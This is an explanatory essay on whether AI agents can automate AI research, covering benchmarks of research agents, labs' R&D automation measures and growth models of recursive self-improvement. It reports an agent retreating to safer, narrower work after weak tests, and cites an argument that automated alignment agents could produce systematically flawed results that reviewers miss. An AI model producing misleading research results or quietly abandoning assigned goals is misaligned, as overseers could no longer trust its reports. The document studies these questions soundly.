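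Another remedy, hyperparameter transfer, reuses settings tuned on a small model so that researchers don't have to tune the large one again. In a wider network, each output sums more inputs, so a training step with the same learning rate changes the output more. The best learning rate therefore usually falls as the network gets wider. µP (maximal update parametrisation) adjusts each layer's learning rate and starting weights to its width. With optimisers such as Adam, it halves the learning rate for the network's internal matrices when the width doubles. A training step then has about the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one, so settings tuned on the narrow network should still work on the wide one.

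*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a simple form of µP to train models at eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, with a single learning rate. µP lets a lab reuse settings across model sizes, but it doesn't ensure that designs rank the same at each size. It would help a lab test B fairly at 10¹⁰, but B would still lose at 10⁶. An unfamiliar layer may also need its own rules for adjusting the settings.

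A simple change can sometimes make small experiments more reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how small and large models rank different training texts. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. It rose above 0.92 when the small models used very low learning rates. It is unclear whether this also works for comparing architectures.

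### What the checks add to the cost of an idea

The relative costs that Lourie and colleagues give are enough for a rough estimate. Here the unit is one training run at 34 million parameters, and "tuned" means 128 runs with different settings, the number they used for one of their two designs:

| Test of one idea | Cost |
|---|---|
| One run at 34 million | 1 |
| One run each at 4, 34 and 134 million | 17 |
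| Tuned at 34 million | 128 |
| Tuned at 4 and 34 million | 130 |
| Tuned at 4 and 34 million, then one run at 134 million with transferred settings | 146 |
| The same, plus one run at 1 billion | 1,170 |
| Tuned at 4, 34 and 134 million | 2,178 |

Once researchers have tuned a design at 34 million parameters, adding a smaller size to estimate the slope takes about 2% more compute. Tuning again at 134 million multiplies the compute by 17. If the settings tuned at 34 million also work at 134 million, a single run at the larger size is enough, and the whole test takes 14% more compute than tuning at 34 million alone.

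Tuning would add the most compute to a search that trains each design once. With a compute budget equal to 10,000 runs at 34 million parameters, the search could test 10,000 ideas with one run each, or about 68 if it also tuned each design and checked it at a larger size. An agent making small edits could reuse the previous design's settings, which would cut the compute per idea from the equivalent of 146 runs to 17, but it might then reject a good layer that needs a different learning rate.

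Most ideas don't need full testing. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) tested rules for promoting designs from short runs to longer ones, and concluded that small experiments are most useful for deciding what not to run next. The rules require repeating unreliable small tests and always including a reference design in the comparison.

A search could also promote some of the losing designs that improve fastest with size. For 1,000 ideas tuned at 4 and 34 million parameters, testing 50 of these at 134 million with transferred settings would add only about 0.6% to the compute. The lab might still reject B. Going from 34 to 134 million parameters increases compute 16-fold, and 16 times 10⁶ is still below the point where the curves cross. B would have a loss of 4.44 against 4.36 for A, so the lab would have to promote it again because the gap was shrinking.

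## What finding a new paradigm would take

Testing designs at several sizes would help a search identify one like B, but only if the search includes that design and measures the right thing. Two past changes in how people build language models show how a search can leave out a design or measure the wrong thing. One replaced recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, with the transformer. The other supplemented pre-training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

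### From recurrent networks to the transformer

Most parts of the transformer existed before 2017. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. A year later, image recognition researchers introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks can learn. In 2017 a team at Google dropped the recurrence and built a translation network from attention, feedforward layers and residual connections.

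An agent that started in 2016 from a recurrent translation network with attention, and kept only single edits that lowered validation loss, would probably have rejected every step towards Google's transformer. Removing the recurrence would have raised the loss, because attention alone treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Labelling each word with its position first would have barely changed the loss, because the recurrent network already processes the words in order. The transformer also trained badly unless the learning rate started near zero and rose over the first few thousand steps.

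An agent that made all the changes together could have seen the benefit in its validation loss, but only with suitable hardware and data. The transformer saves time on GPUs because they can do many of its calculations at once. An agent that compared models after the same number of training steps, rather than hours, would have missed much of this advantage.

Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell on Penn Treebank, which has only about a million words. In 2019 Transformer-XL, an improved transformer, reached a perplexity of 54.5 on that dataset, hardly better than the 55.7 of the recurrent cell that DARTS had found. On WikiText-103, which is about a hundred times larger, Transformer-XL reached 24.0, compared with 33.0 for a largely recurrent network of the same size. The transformer would therefore have had little advantage in a search that used only Penn Treebank.

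The Google team was trying to improve translation. In 2018, OpenAI made a separate decision to train a transformer on thousands of books to predict the next word, then adapt it to other tasks. Its GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 14,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the Google paper. A program searching for better translation would have had no reason to try either step.

### From next-word prediction to checkable answers

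The second change was in what models learn from. After pre-training, a model tries problems in maths or programming, and a program checks its final answers. Training then raises the probability of the reasoning that led to correct answers. Labs had already used reinforcement learning to fit models to human ratings, but OpenAI used checkable answers to train long chains of reasoning for o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek did the same for R1 in 2025. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, from a pre-trained model without human examples of such reasoning, and its score on a US maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links reasoning models to faster progress on three of four measures of capability.

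Validation loss would have pointed the other way. For a question with possible answers y, the two goals are:

loss = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

average reward = Σ q(y) r(y)

Here p(y) is how often answer y follows the question in the text, q(y) is the probability that the model answers y, and r(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so a model with the lowest possible loss makes mistakes as often as the people who wrote the text.

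Suppose 60% of the web pages that answer a question get it right, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. A model that gives each answer as often as the pages do is right 60% of the time and has a loss of 0.97 bits. If reinforcement learning raises its chance of being right to 99%, its loss on the same pages rises to 2.67 bits. The average loss over all text would rise far less, because most text doesn't consist of answers like these, but an agent searching for the lowest validation loss would still discard the change.

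People therefore had to make several choices outside any such search. They changed the goal from matching text to solving problems, measured success by problems solved, collected problems that a program could check, and used much of the computation to have the model write answers instead of read text.

The timing mattered too, because reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces now and then. If a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem in 15% of tries, the chance is 93%. An agent that tried the idea on a weak model would have correctly recorded it as a failure, but that conclusion would no longer have held a few years later.

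### What a search would have to do

The reinforcement-learning case shows that an agent may need to change its own objective. An agent can't learn from a score that it should replace that score. An agent with a broader goal, such as solving more maths problems, could treat next-word prediction as one method among several, but someone would still have to choose that goal.

Both cases involve a temporary loss, which the keep-or-revert rule forbids. Yet greedy search does well in many tests of research agents. *FML-bench* (2026) tested agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and found that a simple hill-climber nearly matched the best agent that explored several branches. The analysis suggests that greedy search works better when improvements are plentiful, and branching search when they are rare. New paradigms are about the rarest kind of improvement, so hill-climbing's good results on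 ordinary tasks are weak evidence that it could find one.

A third requirement is combining distant ideas. The transformer combined attention from translation with residual connections from image recognition. Training on checkable answers combined language models with methods developed largely for games and robot control. None of these parts was new, but picking the right ones is hard. With 500 known techniques, there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three, and each combination may need its own settings before it works.

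These two cases give less support to the last requirement, judging a result before a benchmark exists. Translation tests and maths competitions already existed, and both showed early gains. But in 2017 nobody could test what the transformer would do with 14,000 times as much computation, so the researchers who scaled it up had to rely on results at smaller scales and their own judgement.

Judgement of that kind can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents researching how to make AI systems do what people intend could produce compelling results with systematic errors that neither the agents nor human reviewers detect. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The same problem would arise if no existing test measured the main benefit of a proposed paradigm.

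### Could agents meet these requirements?

The case that AI agents can find a new paradigm starts with how few formal limits they have. An agent can read papers from every field, which should help it combine distant ideas, and it can rewrite any code it has access to, including the objective. People could also let it choose its own questions. Karpathy defended autoresearch on some of these grounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) adds that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench test in 2024 and almost all of them fifteen months later, and calls this ability a prerequisite for original research.

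The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects full automation soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can build its successors on its own less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. He argues from the speed of overall progress, which doesn't directly address whether agents can find a new paradigm, because they might build a successor by doing more of what already works.

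Xu Weixian of the ASI-Evolve project, by contrast, thinks the core ideas always come from people. The winning ASI-Arch designs fit his view, since they mostly recombined known parts.

Recombination doesn't clearly separate agents from people, though, because the transformer was also a recombination. A more useful test is whether agents can choose an unusual combination, keep working on it after bad first results, and tell when it has succeeded. Three studies from 2026 tested parts of this, and each left different choices to the agent.

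### AI4AI-Bench: a fixed score and a free choice of method

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research programs, each with its own way of training or modifying a model. The tasks included using reinforcement learning to teach a language model to solve puzzles, and removing weights from a model with little loss of quality. An agent had four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training algorithm, and could check its ideas with a quick test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a different test, which the agent had not been able to run.

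Every task uses the same scale, on which 0 means a model with no useful information, 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. The 29 configurations averaged 0.166. They covered six systems at different levels of reasoning effort: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 did best, with 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent's code did worse than the original algorithm or produced nothing usable.

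These numbers look worse than they are because a perfect result may be impossible. On one task, it would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem from two years of a hard maths competition. Chi and colleagues also didn't test human researchers, so we can't tell from the scores whether a person would have done better in four hours.

A separate language model sorted 263 of the agents' submissions by whether they altered how the model being trained learns, for example by changing the loss, the learning signal or the data, or only altered how the run goes, for example by training longer or with a different batch size. More than half, 141, altered only the run. The 122 that altered the learning method scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the difference may partly reflect their general ability.

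Higher reasoning effort led agents to try bolder changes. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score roughly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.196. If the caution that Safdar and Saadeldin saw in their agent came partly from too little reasoning, that caution may be easier to fix than it looked.

The puzzle task gave the clearest example of an agent replacing the learning signal. The original program used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of the test puzzles. Five configurations got a perfect score by abandoning reinforcement learning. Instead, the agents generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves.

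Agents can therefore change an objective when someone else has decided how the final result is scored. But imitation learning is an old technique, and it worked here because the agents could write a program that already solved the puzzles. No such program exists for most problems where researchers want a better training method.

### Automated researchers that beat human first drafts

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a harder research problem that still had benchmarks. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception and power seeking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each method with about 30 minutes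 of training on one GPU, using models with two to seven billion parameters.

The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark data, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

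Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 methods, so it almost certainly reflects some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

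In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need people to tell them where to start on problems with good benchmarks.

The agents stayed close to well-known work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an influential approach from 2023. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers over others, mostly with a standard method called DPO. Trying a wider variety of ideas was not associated with better scores, so the agents had little incentive to explore.

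The automated search produced more novel methods when the rules required novelty. Chen and colleagues ran it again for sycophancy and power seeking, accepting a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas had scored 36 and 41. The new methods matched or beat the old ones on the benchmarks. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the new power-seeking method did much better than the old one, but the new sycophancy method did worse.

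This is evidence that agents can produce unconventional ideas, although it depends on how one language model rated novelty and on only two behaviours. It also suggests that agents are usually conservative because of how people set up the search. None of the methods came close to a new paradigm, and the half-hour training limit would have ruled out most ideas that need scale.

### Open questions without a score

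Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a benchmark, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Agents had to write a paper answering each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

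In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to cover its own usage, further credit for renting GPUs, and access to the web. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%.

Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. It repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. Most coauthors had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not fix. The human authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and one minor result on personas interested them.

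It failed at the next step. On the table-data question, it tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. On personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

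Each time, the agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it poorly and moved to something safer. This is the same mistake as abandoning the transformer after one bad run without its positional encodings.

The agent put its papers through about fifteen rounds of AI review and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

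Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. The model used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, though it found a real dataset to test on. The software is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures.

The evidence is thin. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Opus 5, released later, might do better. But the task was much easier than finding a new paradigm, because people had already chosen a question they knew could lead to a paper.

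### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

The laboratories have better models and more computing power than most outside researchers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish measures of how much research their systems do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

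By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone stepped in to help at least once. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

It also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. That result is hard to interpret because deciding what to work on takes far fewer words than writing code. The statement about who sets priorities is better evidence that agents do not choose the direction.

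Anthropic reports a different measure, an R&D automation index that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude at least collaborated with a person on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

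Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its work records and messages from July 2026. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so Anthropic was using its own model to grade that model's contribution. A system that leads a task from a high-level instruction may have had no part in deciding that the task was worth doing.

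METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

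Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

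### Large gains without a new paradigm

The same assessment suggests that AI can speed up progress without finding a new paradigm. METR thinks AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, mainly because people used it as a research assistant.

Agents can remove waste from training code, find better data and settings, and run more of the experiments that people propose. In an early test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that raised the model's score on ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. It used about 2,400 examples and no new training method. The score covers only those behaviours, but companies put considerable effort into fixing several of them.

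Anthropic considers a future in which efficiency keeps improving and people continue to set the direction. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder. People might still be the ones to find the next paradigm, but sooner, because they could test many more of their ideas.

Chi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this can go on indefinitely. Code can only get as fast as the chip allows, and the supply of human text is finite, so they expect most lasting gains to come from better training algorithms. Those algorithms don't have to be new paradigms either. The Adam optimiser has made training cheaper for every lab that has used it since 2014, without changing the basic way of building models.

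### How to recognise a paradigm found by AI

A convincing case would need evidence about the new approach and about the system that found it. The approach would have to be more than a new setting or layer. It would also have to beat a well-tuned version of the existing approach at several model sizes for the same total cost, or do something useful that the existing approach can't. An independent group should be able to reproduce the result.

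Complete records would have to show that the agent chose the research direction. If a researcher told it to replace next-word prediction with learning in a simulated world, the researcher would deserve most of the credit for the idea, even if the agent wrote all the code. The central idea should also not appear in earlier papers, though its parts could be old, as the transformer's were.

None of the systems discussed so far has produced such a result. ASI-Arch kept next-word prediction, AutoML-Zero rediscovered methods that people already used, and the agents that solved the puzzles in AI4AI-Bench relied on imitation learning. METR's assessment, which covers only Anthropic, makes it unlikely that the company had a paradigm found by its own AI in October 2026.

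A lab might also keep such a discovery secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had removed details from METR's report partly because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even if a discovery were published, researchers could take years to recognise its importance. When the transformer was published in 2017, for example, it looked like a better way to translate between languages.

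## What each further gain costs and when gains compound

Even without a new paradigm, a long series of ordinary improvements could keep speeding up AI development, as long as each one helps research more than it makes the next one harder to find.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose progress comes in steps, and each step doubles the efficiency of a lab's software. If each step multiplies the lab's monthly research output by g and needs q times as much work as the one before, then it takes q/g times as long.

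If g is 2 and the first step takes 12 months, the outcome depends on q:

| q | First three steps (months) | Tenth step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75 | 0.9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27 | 38 years | 113 years |

In all three cases, the lab ends up doing research about a thousand times as fast as at the start. When q is 3, progress slows but never stops.

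Gains compound even in that last case. If the improvements did not speed up the lab's own research (g = 1), the first three steps would take 12, 36 and 108 months, and all ten would take nearly 30,000 years. Compounding cuts the total to 113 years, but each step still takes longer than the last.

The searches described earlier mostly had a g close to 1. Genesys, for example, used the same language models throughout, so a better design did not make the next one easier to find. Its gains shrank because q was above 1 and g was too close to 1 to offset it.

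When q is 1.5, the model implies infinitely many steps within 48 months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme case in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Such a model can describe part of the process, but something must eventually slow it down, such as a physical limit or a minimum generation time.

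The value of q also doesn't have to stay constant. In a growth spurt, it rises as the easy gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues show that it also rises when AI improves only one of two necessary processes. If AI can speed up only 60 hours of a 100-hour training run, it must make that part six times faster to halve the total. It can't halve the total again, because the other 40 hours remain.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, since many researchers have observed that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that reaches only the lower branches soon runs out of apples, however fast it works. A better model might reach higher, so a new generation could start another burst of gains after the previous one had run out.

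### The growth equation

Economists usually write the same idea as an equation for continuous growth, based on a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.7, it raises the rate by only 62%.
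- β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, percentage growth keeps falling. The result changes if AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the lab's computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software:

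L = C · A

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be. The coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day, and models on one research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer. They also assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, which might not be true of the first ones.

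Substituting C · A for L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only when λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent 1 + λ − β greater than 1. Because β is positive, this condition is equivalent to the returns to research, r = λ/β, being greater than 1.

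The step model follows from this equation. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies research output by g = 2^λ and the work needed for the next doubling by q = 2^β, so r = log g / log q. With λ = 1, g is 2, and the three cases in the table have r values of 1.71, 1 and 0.63.

Some authors define r differently, such as Ord, who uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 2 but Ord's r is 1.5. Both measures pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether growth speeds up, but their values are not interchangeable.

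The equation also assumes that growth depends on a fixed power of A, which nobody has established. Ord considers the alternative dA/dt = A · log A. If A starts at 2 and first doubles in 12 months, the next three doublings would take about 7, 5 and 3.9 months. Growth still speeds up, but the doubling times shrink slowly enough that their sum has no upper limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite.

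### How researchers estimate r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In the Jones model, this ratio equals r when efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, which happens only if the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of further gains.

For example, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months. If the number of researchers doubled every 12 months over the same period, r would be 12/8, or 1.5. But their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months would put r anywhere between 0.9 and 2.4. The uncertainty in that estimate alone leaves open whether progress would speed up.

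The best-known study of the difficulty of research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. They saw a similar pattern in other fields, including agriculture and drug development.

This result shows only that β is above 0, or equivalently that q is above 1, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The work needed for each doubling of chip performance rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14% per doubling. With a q of 1.14, r would be about 5.

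That r doesn't carry over to AI software. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's group measured research input by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. An AI that improved only software would work with roughly the same equipment, so its r would be lower.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this kind of model to software in 2024. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on those estimates in 2025, as did Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, so the second paper adds little independent evidence about r. Davidson and Houlden also modelled the initial jump in speed from automation and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten at about 20%, though they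 call these figures guesses.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1. This is weak evidence that r is above 1.

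### Why the estimates are unreliable

Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers in each field by counting the people who had published papers in it. This leaves out people whose work inside companies is unpublished, and the count depends on how the field is defined. The error matters if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number included.

Chips are another problem, because labs gained computing power and researchers at the same time. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments, or from ideas such as the transformer that pay off more at larger scales. Suppose that doubling both researchers and chips produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency, and that each contributes half. Doubling the researchers alone would then produce only 0.7 doublings. The measured r would be above 1, but progress from an AI workforce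 with a fixed supply of chips would slow down.

Estimates of r usually measure the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research gives similar returns on both.

Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better ways to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. If adding researchers can't make up for a lack of ability, gains in ability are worth more than the equation implies.

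A more direct approach is to record what each gain costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes an attempt to do this for the NanoGPT speedrun. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or around $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

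At that rate, doubling the speed takes about 70 such gains and 1,100 hours. But the rate is an average over the whole contest, and METR calls it very uncertain. To estimate q, researchers would need to know whether the fifth doubling took more hours than the first.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare how much progress they make. Since this would be expensive, they propose a cheaper version in which managers estimate how much faster their team would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The estimates would reflect only what managers believe, but they would separate the effect of adding researchers from that of adding computing power.

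### How fast progress would speed up

The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. The growth rate changes with A^(λ−β), so how quickly progress speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β.

Chan and colleagues average the estimates by Ho and Whitfill and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software progress alone, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

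This λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas the usual model assumes that some of their work overlaps and λ is at most 1. When efficiency and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the data can determine the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone. The same r is therefore compatible with very different speeds:

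| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Total gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months | about 15 million-fold |

The last column matters as much as the time because software may reach a limit before progress speeds up that much. If extra researchers add little, software has to become millions of times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and the limit may come long before that. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much software can improve before it does.

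The result also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If it took eight months instead of 4.5, the 17 months would become about 30.

All these figures assume that AI already does all the research, that nothing else slows progress, and that r stays constant. Jones's model has also been tested mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. The calculation is best read as showing that an r only slightly above 1 could matter within a few years, rather than as a forecast.

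### Are gains compounding fast enough now?

AI does only part of the research today, so doubling the efficiency of a lab's software does not double its research output. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the feedback loop into three parts. AI progress can speed itself up, with no extra people or chips, if:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

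They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

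To estimate the real figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the threshold.

In the step model, 9% per point gives a g of about 1.5 for each doubling of efficiency. With r = 1 and λ = 1, q is 2. If the lab stopped adding people and chips, the two steps after a 12-month step would therefore take about 16 and 22 months. Labs have kept adding both, which is one reason progress hasn't slowed.

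The 9% depends on a survey of how productive people felt, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

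The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different r. This table keeps the growth of research input at threefold a year and recalculates the rest:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 | about 42% |
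| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, the figure used in the paper | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 | about 7% |

On the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 9% a point would be enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which measure of that progress is right, as well as on the survey.

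However, 9% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that research increases as much as people's productivity does, although research also depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself.

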